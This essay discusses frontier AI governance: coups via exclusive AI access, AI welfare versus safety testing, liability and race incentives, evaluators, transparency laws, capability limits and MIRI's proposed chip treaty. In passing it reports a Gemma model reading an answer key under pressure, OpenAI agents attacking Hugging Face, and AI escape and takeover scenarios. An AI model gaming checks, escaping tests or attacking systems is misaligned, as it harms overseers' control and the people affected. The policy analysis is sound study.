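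In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make. If one person in 100 million would try to use one in a given year, that would be 80 people worldwide. Police who stopped 99% of them would still miss one about every 15 months. Bostrom concludes that the world will stay vulnerable until it closes the gaps in both policing and global governance. He treats this as a reason to strengthen surveillance, but one that other reasons could outweigh. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

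Whoever ran the surveillance, or chose who could use the strongest AI, would gain enormous power. Forethought summarises work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how AI could help someone seize control of a country. They worry about AI systems loyal to one leader rather than to an institution, systems with secret loyalties that nobody can detect, and small groups with exclusive access to the abilities a coup would need, such as hacking and weapons design. A list of trusted users could create that kind of exclusive access.

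Suppose a developer reserves its best hacking model for the government, and a president about to lose an election orders the security service to use it against the opposition's computers. The developer's identity checks won't stop this, because the security service is on the approved list, and the opposition has no comparable model to defend itself with.

Approving more users would spread the power but create more openings for criminals. If each trusted organisation has an independent 1% chance per year of letting a criminal in, the chance that at least one does is 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Anthropic's Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months.

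To divide power over AI, Forethought suggests that armed forces could buy it from several suppliers, more than one branch of government could oversee its use, and security rules could limit even senior executives' access. Developers could also train models to refuse to help with a coup. These safeguards would be much harder to maintain if one company or country controlled a superintelligence, since that company or country might become something like a world government. Yet Bostrom and colleagues thought it might be worth favouring paths that give one actor a decisive advantage, which that actor could use to stabilise the world if cooperation were about to fail.

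The philosopher Philip Pettit's work suggests an objection even to a kindly gatekeeper. Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that Pettit thinks someone dominates others if he could interfere with them as he pleased, even if he never does. Rost adds that separate checks on a superintelligence would start to fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee it. A court, a parliament and an auditor would amount to one check if they all relied on a developer's model to investigate that developer.

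Restricted access is therefore easiest to defend when it applies to a few specific skills, such as designing viruses, and when the developer isn't the only one deciding who gets access. It is much harder to defend for a system that outperforms all others at everything.

### Could safety work wrong an AI system?

Developers check whether an AI system is safe by monitoring it and deceiving it about whether test scenarios are real, and they alter it when it misbehaves. Doing this to an innocent person would be seriously wrong. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) ask what follows if some AI systems have *moral standing*, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake.

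The main example is Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that a fictional company, OpenMind, builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. OpenMind stages fake escapes to see what she will do, erases her memories of them, changes her values when she chooses badly and deletes many copies of her. One stage takes just under two years, but Emma runs so fast that she experiences about ten million years.

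Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind may wrong her in ten ways: by creating her for its own purposes, destroying copies of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, spying on her, exploiting her labour, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her any political say. The company would have to avoid or justify all ten. It would also have to show that it hadn't missed any others, which is difficult because a mind unlike ours might suffer in ways we can't imagine. Yet some of the ten, such as deceiving her about tests, seem essential to safety.

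OpenMind would still wrong Emma if it tried to make up for the harm by giving her a great deal of pleasure, just as a man who helps a colleague get a pay rise still wrongs her if he later punches her. Pleasure for one copy of Emma also does nothing for a copy that the company has deleted. If OpenMind instead trained her to want to serve, she couldn't have consented to the training that gave her this wish. Finally, OpenMind could say that a crueller rival would otherwise win the market, but Bradley and Saad, like Polborn, consider this excuse self-fulfilling.

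They think even a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's would be enough to require a justification. At that probability, her ten million years amount to 100,000 expected years of mistreating someone who matters. They apply the same reasoning to advanced successors of today's chatbots. In a 2020 survey they cite, 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 22% rejected it or leaned against it.

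Still, there are good reasons to doubt that today's systems have moral standing. A chatbot learns from human writing, so it could write convincingly about pain without feeling any. Consciousness may depend on biology, in which case no program on an ordinary chip could suffer. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes the neuroscientist Anil Seth's worry that treating AI as conscious when it isn't would make it harder to control, waste resources and leave users open to exploitation. *Against AI Welfare* (2025) argues that care should go to living beings first.

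Philosophers disagree about whether wellbeing requires consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that AI agents can have wellbeing without it, and Veit replies in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that their arguments fail.

In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, McClelland (2026) argues that estimates of AI consciousness are too unreliable to support a rule such as "take precautions above 1%". He proposes the easier question of whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. We don't need to know whether sharks are conscious to say that they don't experience colour, because they lack the cells needed to tell colours apart. Similarly, an AI system with nothing resembling pleasure or pain can't suffer, whether or not it is conscious. McClelland thinks that using this test to avoid building systems that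 might suffer is a promising policy.

It might already be hard to show that some current models meet these conditions. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rejected answers from Gemma 3, a Google model. The model showed more signs of frustration and broke more rules, reading an answer key 38 percentage points more often. Further training reduced both. The results are preliminary and don't show that Gemma felt anything, but they suggest that a developer could sometimes make a model safer by treating it better, so safety and good treatment don't always conflict.

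Some precautions are easy to take. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, for example, that Anthropic lets some of its models end persistently abusive conversations. Bradley and Saad go much further, suggesting a worldwide pause on more advanced systems until there is a plan for both safety and ethical treatment. Failing that, they suggest a tax that rises with a system's signs of moral standing and with how badly its owner treats it.

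MINT Lab's *AI Welfare* reports expert forecasts of a 4.5% or higher chance of conscious AI existing in 2025, and a 50% chance by 2050. Even at 4.5%, deceiving a model to test whether it would attack people seems justified, because the deception may do the model little harm and the test could protect billions of people. Safety may also be in the models' own interest. Carl Shulman argues in *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare. Distressing a model for no safety purpose is harder to justify. The case for not building Emma at all is very strong.

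### When the public chooses badly

Suppose a country of 50 million adults holds a referendum on building a superintelligence. A citizens' assembly has studied the project and told voters that it has a 5% chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe. The voters approve it by 60% to 40% because they expect it to double their incomes. The vote is informed and binding, as voluntariness seems to require. But the 30 million people who voted yes make up less than 0.4% of the people the project puts at risk.

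A worldwide vote would answer that objection but wouldn't make the project any safer. If humanity also split 60 to 40, more than three billion people would face the danger against their will.

Voters can also approve an injustice that endangers nobody abroad. Suppose they decide that prisoners must label violent images for the project without pay. The majority's consent can't replace the prisoners' consent. Many constitutions deal with this by preventing an ordinary majority from overriding certain rights and letting courts enforce those rights.

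Some people would rather leave the decision to experts. Rost cites the philosopher Jason Brennan, who argues that voters' incompetence justifies restricting who takes part in politics. David Estlund replies that knowing better than other people doesn't give anyone the right to rule them. The political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that any group had shown the knowledge such rulers would need. OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to continue its test after an alert supports Dahl's doubt.

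Experts could have a narrower role, like that of aviation regulators, who can ground an unsafe plane but don't decide where people fly. An expert body could block any AI project above a fixed level of risk and leave the public to decide on the rest. That would protect people from the most reckless votes without giving experts every decision about AI.

### Three ways to decide

Some conflicts would remain under any policy, and somebody would have to settle them. Suppose a medical AI would save 2 million lives over ten years but has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected toll is 800,000 deaths. Suppose also that only the system's safety is in doubt, because an informed public around the world has approved it, its developer has treated everyone fairly, and only vetted hospitals can use it.

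A strict ranking of the conditions would settle the matter, with each lower condition used only to break ties. Philosophers call this *lexical priority*, because dictionaries sort words the same way, by first letter and then by second. If safety ranks first, doing nothing is better than going ahead with the medical AI, even if its risk were one in a billion. If public agreement ranks first, the AI goes ahead. The result depends entirely on the ranking, which people would dispute.

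Another approach is to set a minimum standard for each condition, such as a risk of at most one in a million, approval by two-thirds of the public, no forced labour and outside control over who gets access. The medical AI fails at its present level of risk but would pass if researchers made it a hundred times safer. Rost uses a similar rule to judge proposals for giving a superintelligence authority over people, and rejects any proposal that fails even one of six requirements.

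One could instead trade the conditions off against each other by comparing total gains and losses. The 2 million lives saved outweigh 800,000 expected deaths, so the AI would go ahead, as it would at any risk below one in 4,000.

The three approaches also differ on other versions of the case:

| Version of the medical AI | Safety first | Minimum for each | Trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 2 million; risk of 1 in 10,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Build |
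| Saves 2 million; risk of 1 in a million | Refuse | Build | Build |
| The same, but the developer forces 1,000 prisoners to test its drugs | Refuse | Refuse | Build, unless the wrong outweighs almost 2 million lives |
| Saves 5,000; risk of 1 in a million | Refuse | Build | Refuse, since 8,000 expected deaths outweigh the gain |

Putting safety strictly first would forbid almost everything and ignore the patients who die waiting for a cure. Minimums can allow a risk that brings almost no benefit, as in the last row. Trade-offs avoid both problems, but they allow forced experiments if the benefit is large enough, and they require figures that nobody has. If the true risk in the first row were three in 10,000, the expected deaths would be 2.4 million and the verdict would be the opposite. A company in a race could choose whichever estimate let it proceed. It could also underestimate the risk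 to get under a fixed limit, but it couldn't raise that limit by promising more cures.

It therefore seems best to use minimums to rule out the worst options and trade-offs to choose among the rest. The options considered should include more than building the AI or doing nothing. Suppose a narrower medical tool, of the kind Aguirre recommends, would save 1.4 million lives with no risk of catastrophe. The riskier general system would save 2 million, or 1.2 million after subtracting the deaths it is expected to cause, so none of the three approaches would justify choosing it. But a developer racing to build the general system has little reason to find out how many lives the narrow one could save.

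## Laws, inspections and treaties that could bind every developer

A law could give that developer a reason to look by making it pay for any harm the general system caused, but the law would have to bind its rivals too. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the document Anthropic filed before selling shares that the company will admit outside evaluators voluntarily, but thinks any slowdown has to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic did delay one model on its own a month later, but neither investors nor the public can count on it doing so again.

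### A penalty for causing a catastrophe

In the two-developer race, the prize is worth 100 and each developer does better by skipping its safety work, whatever the other does. Suppose a government now charges a penalty *F* to a developer whose system causes a catastrophe, and nothing to its rival. Two careful developers each win half the time, and a careful winner's system causes a catastrophe 2% of the time, so each has a 1% chance of paying. A careless developer with a careful rival wins 75% of the time and then fails 20% of the time, so its chance of paying is 15%. The other two cases work the same way:

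| A developer's choice | Payoff if the rival is careful | Payoff if the rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 49 − 0.01*F* | 24.5 − 0.005*F* |
| Careless | 60 − 0.15*F* | 40 − 0.10*F* |

When its rival is careful, a developer does better by being careful too if 0.14*F* is more than 11, so the penalty *F* must be above about 79. If the rival is careless, the penalty must be above about 163, because 0.095*F* has to exceed 15.5.

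If the penalty is below 79, both developers are careless, as before. If it is above 163, both are careful, whatever each expects the other to do. Between those figures the race becomes a stag hunt, in which mutual care and mutual carelessness are both stable and the outcome depends on trust. With a penalty of 100, a developer gains 3 by being careful if its rival is careful and loses 6 if its rival is careless, so it has to be at least 67% sure that its rival will be careful. With a penalty of 150, it needs to be only 11% sure.

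In the same race, a catastrophe that hurt all developers equally had thresholds of 81 and 344. The second was much higher because a careful developer also suffered from its rival's disaster. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned investors of this kind of loss, saying a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Liability works better than a general backlash because only the developer at fault pays.

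Courts would make mistakes, though. If they held the right company liable only half the time, the thresholds would double to about 157 and 326.

### When the penalty is larger than the company

A company can't pay more than it has. Suppose each developer in the race has assets worth 60 and the law sets the penalty at 200. A court could collect only 60, even if the law raised the penalty to 2,000. Because 60 is below the first threshold, both developers would still be careless.

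Insurance could fill the gap in principle, since an insurer would pay the victims and charge careless developers more. But Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate". National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, which quotes the filing, adds that insurers are already drafting broad exclusions for AI. They did much the same for cyberattacks before a separate market for cyber insurance developed. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had raised $60 billion from investors, had at most about $300 million of cover for AI risks.

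Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share offering, according to Mowshowitz, and the offering raised another $81 billion. At $10 million per life, the total would compensate the families of about 21,000 people. But the company had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, so its suppliers would claim much of the money. Shareholders would also lose the value of their shares, but they would lose no more in a disaster a hundred times worse than one that bankrupts the company.

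Liability still suits harms that a company can pay for, including all the harm AI agents have caused so far. Amodei wants to keep it alongside new safety rules, and he doesn't want compliance with those rules to protect a careless company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability isn't enough on its own.

A government could also fine a developer for carelessness without waiting for a catastrophe. In the race, an expected fine of more than 11 makes care the best response to a careful rival, and one of more than 15.5 makes care the best choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors caught half of all careless developers, a fine of 32 would be enough. This fine is about a fifth of the penalty needed after a catastrophe, and a developer with assets of 60 could pay it. However, somebody has to notice the carelessness in time.

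### Sharing the prize

Penalties give developers more reason to avoid losing control of a system. A *windfall clause* makes winning the race less valuable, because developers agree in advance that whoever earns enormous profits from AI will give part of them away.

Suppose the winner must give a share *w* of the prize to the loser. A careless developer with a careful rival then expects 60 − 35.5*w*, because it gives up part of its own 60 and receives part of its rival's 24.5. Once *w* exceeds 31%, this is less than the 49 it would expect if it were careful too. A careful developer with a careless rival expects 24.5 + 35.5*w*, which is more than the 40 it would expect from being careless once *w* exceeds 44%. If developers agreed to share a little under half the prize, both would be careful, and nobody would have to collect money from a ruined company.

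Most proposals would send the money to good causes instead of rivals, which has a weaker effect. If the winner gave half its prize to the public, every payoff in the original race would halve, and developers would still do better by being careless unless they cared about the same causes. However, the penalties needed to deter carelessness would also halve, to about 39 and 82. Such a clause would do more to fulfill the ethical duty to share the gains than to improve safety.

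Developers would have to sign the contract before anyone knew who was winning, because a clear leader has little to gain from it. The contract would also have to keep binding the winner after it succeeded. OpenAI, for example, removed the caps on its investors' returns when they became inconvenient, well before any profits had reached the caps.

### What each instrument covers

Some of the following instruments are law, and others are only proposals or voluntary arrangements. None would secure all four conditions.

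| Instrument | What it checks | Who enforces it | What it leaves mostly untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| State transparency laws | Published safety plans and incident reports | State officials, mainly through fines | Public agreement to building the models; fair treatment of writers and data workers |
| The EU's AI Act | Risk assessments, security and copyright policies | The European Commission | Public agreement; data workers |
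| Embedded evaluators | Whether a developer follows its own safety practices | Nobody, though evaluators can publish | Public agreement; ethical conduct |
| Amodei's five principles | Risks before training, internal use and release | A federal agency that could block a model | Ethical conduct |
| OpenAI's capability limits | A model's ability, and whether people can monitor it | Nobody yet | Public agreement; ethical conduct; misuse of models below the limit |
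| The Sanders–Casar bill | Whether AI surpasses human abilities | The US government | Ethical conduct; misuse of weaker models |
| MIRI's proposed treaty | Computer chips, training and research | The United States, China and their partners | Ethical conduct; misuse of existing models |

A law has some public agreement behind it, because voters elected the legislators who passed it and can replace them. But the laws now in force regulate how developers build frontier AI and don't give the public a say in whether they should build it.

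### Transparency laws and the European Union

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, classes both, along with Illinois's SB 315, as transparency laws. He says such laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents, so that legislators can later write rules for dangers they understand. Anthropic supported all three.

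California doesn't require developers to pass an outside audit or get the state's approval before a release. It can fine them up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine them up to $3 million for a repeat violation. If the prize in the race is worth $100 billion, the expected fine would have to be at least $11 billion to change any developer's choice. The laws probably work better through embarrassment, because journalists and a company's own employees can hold it to the plan it publishes.

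Developers can also follow the letter of such laws without serving their purpose. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separately. He also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. The duty to report incidents starts only when a company knows about one, and OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

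The European Union has more power. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These two duties cover a small part of the ethical condition. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so at that rate its largest fine would be about $2 billion. That is still small by the standards of the race, but losing the European market would cost Anthropic much more.

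These powers mainly concern models that companies offer in Europe, but the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never for sale anywhere.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator can see what a company does before the company has a product. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* recounts that Amodei, in the September essay that led to the industry's pledges, wanted evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. Such checks would help when penalties are in the middle range, where a developer will be careful if it is confident that its rivals are too.

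The access has varied a lot. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives Anthropic's terms, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) gives OpenAI's, though its publisher is suing OpenAI:

| Evaluator | Access | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company hardware, office space and internal systems | Narrow redactions; customer data, legal advice and model architecture are off limits |
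| SecureBio at Anthropic | The biological and chemical chapter of one risk report | Whether it may publish |
| METR at OpenAI | "Agreed access", which OpenAI hasn't defined | A scope narrower than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months of work inside the company | Which staff it meets; information OpenAI withholds for security or commercial reasons |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Some models, documents and researchers | Approval of each in advance |
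| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to models and systems | Terms not published in detail |

METR can publicly challenge Anthropic's redactions but cannot reveal the redacted material. OpenAI often approves the individual members of an evaluator's team. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let in four credible organisations, though the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge.

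Even limited access for outside reviewers can be useful. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Though not false, the public statement was more reassuring than the private one, and without METR nobody outside the company would have known. Readers still can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted it.

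Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. But the company chooses them, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. A government could remove that reason by assigning evaluators and paying them from a levy on the industry.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who answer to a government that can give banks orders, but METR can't order Anthropic to fix anything. The power to give orders matters as much as access. Examiners had found many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it collapsed in March 2023, but they didn't make the bank fix them in time.

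### Amodei's five principles

Amodei would give a government agency that power. In June he proposed tests and audits like those for aircraft, with the authority to block or reverse a model's release. His November essay goes further. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five principles, which would apply only to companies at the frontier:

1. Developers assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as before release, and they report serious incidents.
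2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine models for biological, cyber and national security risks and for loss of control. Regulators can block training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model waits 60 to 90 days before it helps to build its successors, except through safety work. An agency can extend the wait.
5. Regulators block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

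The first two principles would have covered OpenAI's research model, which most existing rules miss. The fourth deals with recursive self-improvement. Suppose the first model takes 120 days to build, and each new model shortens the time to build the next by a third. The build times are then 120, 80, 53 and 36 days, and so on, and their total never exceeds 360 days. In this simplified example, AI would go through any number of generations within a year. If developers had to wait 90 days before using each new model to build the next, the second would arrive on day 290 and the third on day 433.

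The calculation exaggerates both the danger and the remedy, because a shortage of chips would slow runaway progress and older models could keep working during the wait. But it explains why Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If each model helped to build the next, a 60-day wait would limit the series to six models a year, and a 90-day wait to four, however fast research became. People would have at least 60 or 90 days to study each model. Anthropic has told investors that it might otherwise lack the time, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

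A 60-day wait would still allow six generations a year, which is very fast. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today" (Common Dreams, 2026). He is right about the wait, since a developer that now produces a model every four months could double its pace and still comply. How much the law slowed developers would depend on whether the agency extended the wait and on the thresholds in the fifth principle, for which Amodei gives no numbers.

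### Limits on capability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could raise as safety methods improve. To pass the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. OpenAI would judge whether a model's ability has reached a limit largely by perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text.

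OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower score is better. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model gives the correct next piece of text a typical probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5, which scored about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4, at 0.91, could reason usefully in steps, and a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

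A regulator would therefore have to choose a limit without knowing what models on either side of it could do. The score also misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being released almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

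Two companies' scores also can't be compared directly, because models divide text into pieces of different lengths. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 pieces and scores 0.8 on each, for a total of 80. Another predicts the whole passage equally well but splits it into 80 longer pieces, so it scores 1.0 on each, and the higher score makes it look much weaker. An agency could correct for this by scoring models per character on its own secret text. Mint's *Explained* also reports Pachocki's point that nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, small improvements will represent larger gains in ability.

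Measuring perplexity has one advantage over counting computing power, since a more efficient training method lowers a model's perplexity but doesn't show up in a count of chips. It could be useful as one test among several, but Pachocki set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress has passed comprehensive regulation. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for less, since its prohibition could end once scientists and the public were satisfied. Many of the Americans who told pollsters that they opposed superhuman AI also want less than the Act would impose.

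Enforcing the ban would also require a way to recognise a superintelligence before anyone finished building one, which is the same measurement problem OpenAI faces. The ban would apply only in the United States.

### A treaty that counts chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe how a worldwide halt could work. They all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore propose that the two countries lead a coalition and use sanctions and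 other pressure to bring in everyone else.

The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anyone could freely train a model with fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> operations. A developer would need approval and monitoring to use between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and training above 10<sup>24</sup> would be illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that upper limit, so the treaty would forbid companies to train another like it, though people could keep using existing models.

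Governments can check these limits because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, power use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Coalition members would track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices in the chips might report whether someone was training a new model or only running an existing one.

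The limit is as low as 16 chips in order to slow down very large computations. If each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, 16 chips would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone who secretly linked 100 such groups could perform 10<sup>24</sup> in about a week, so inspectors would also have to look for unusual purchases.

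Better training methods would gradually make any fixed limit on computing power ineffective. If they halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, after three years a legal model could match one that takes 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today, twice as many as DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier. This ban would be the hardest part to verify, because a new idea can't be detected by its electricity use, so they suggest interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

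They acknowledge that under the treaty the world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The treaty would also create some new openings for authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present course does. They admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

So far, the United States and China have agreed on much less. In September 2026 the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call might persuade Chinese officials that it wasn't a deliberate attack. But a hotline doesn't limit what either side builds, and neither side can use it to check whether the other is telling the truth. Washington and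 Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, a delay that would be long in AI.

### Who would control the regulators

Many critics expect the companies to end up controlling whatever agency regulates them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with much of Amodei's November essay but says that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill. According to Common Dreams, this was an industry draft that would override some state laws and restrict the government's power to block models, except when they pose an imminent catastrophic threat. Amodei has promised to make stronger legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes a good test, in which somebody writes the bill that the essay describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it.

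Aviation, Amodei's model for AI regulation, has had this problem too. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress then tightened the rules. AI regulators would be more tempted to delegate, since the companies employ most of the people who understand the models.

Companies might capture the agency that regulates them, which is a reason to design it carefully, but leaving the decisions to the companies would give them complete control. Amodei would let states go further than federal law, and a company would find it harder to capture fifty regulators than one. Exempting smaller companies also partly answers the complaint that regulation protects incumbents, though a newcomer would face the full cost of the rules as it reached the frontier.

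Weak enforcement is harder to fix. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that regulating models one at a time will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They warn that companies would carry on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". The best reply is to make developers prove their models are safe, as aircraft makers must, so that unclear evidence stops a model. This would also block some harmless models. If safety evidence stayed as poor as it is now, the rule would amount to a pause in frontier development, which Amodei says he doesn't want.

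An agency with the power to block dangerous models could also block a model because it displeased the president. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. The danger is real, but officials already have much of this power without a dedicated law. In 2026 the US government declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain after the company refused its terms, and separately ordered it to suspend two models. Amodei's plan would at least require officials to follow clear procedures before they blocked a model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Requiring officials to publish their reasons and letting the company appeal to a court would make it harder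 for them to punish a company for its politics.

Courts couldn't restrain a treaty's governing council in the same way. Under MIRI's plan, the United States and China would start as the council's only members. If they used inspections to spy on other countries' industries, or kept the best permitted uses of AI for themselves, those countries would have little recourse. Scher and colleagues would let other powerful states join the council but want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly when the technology changes.
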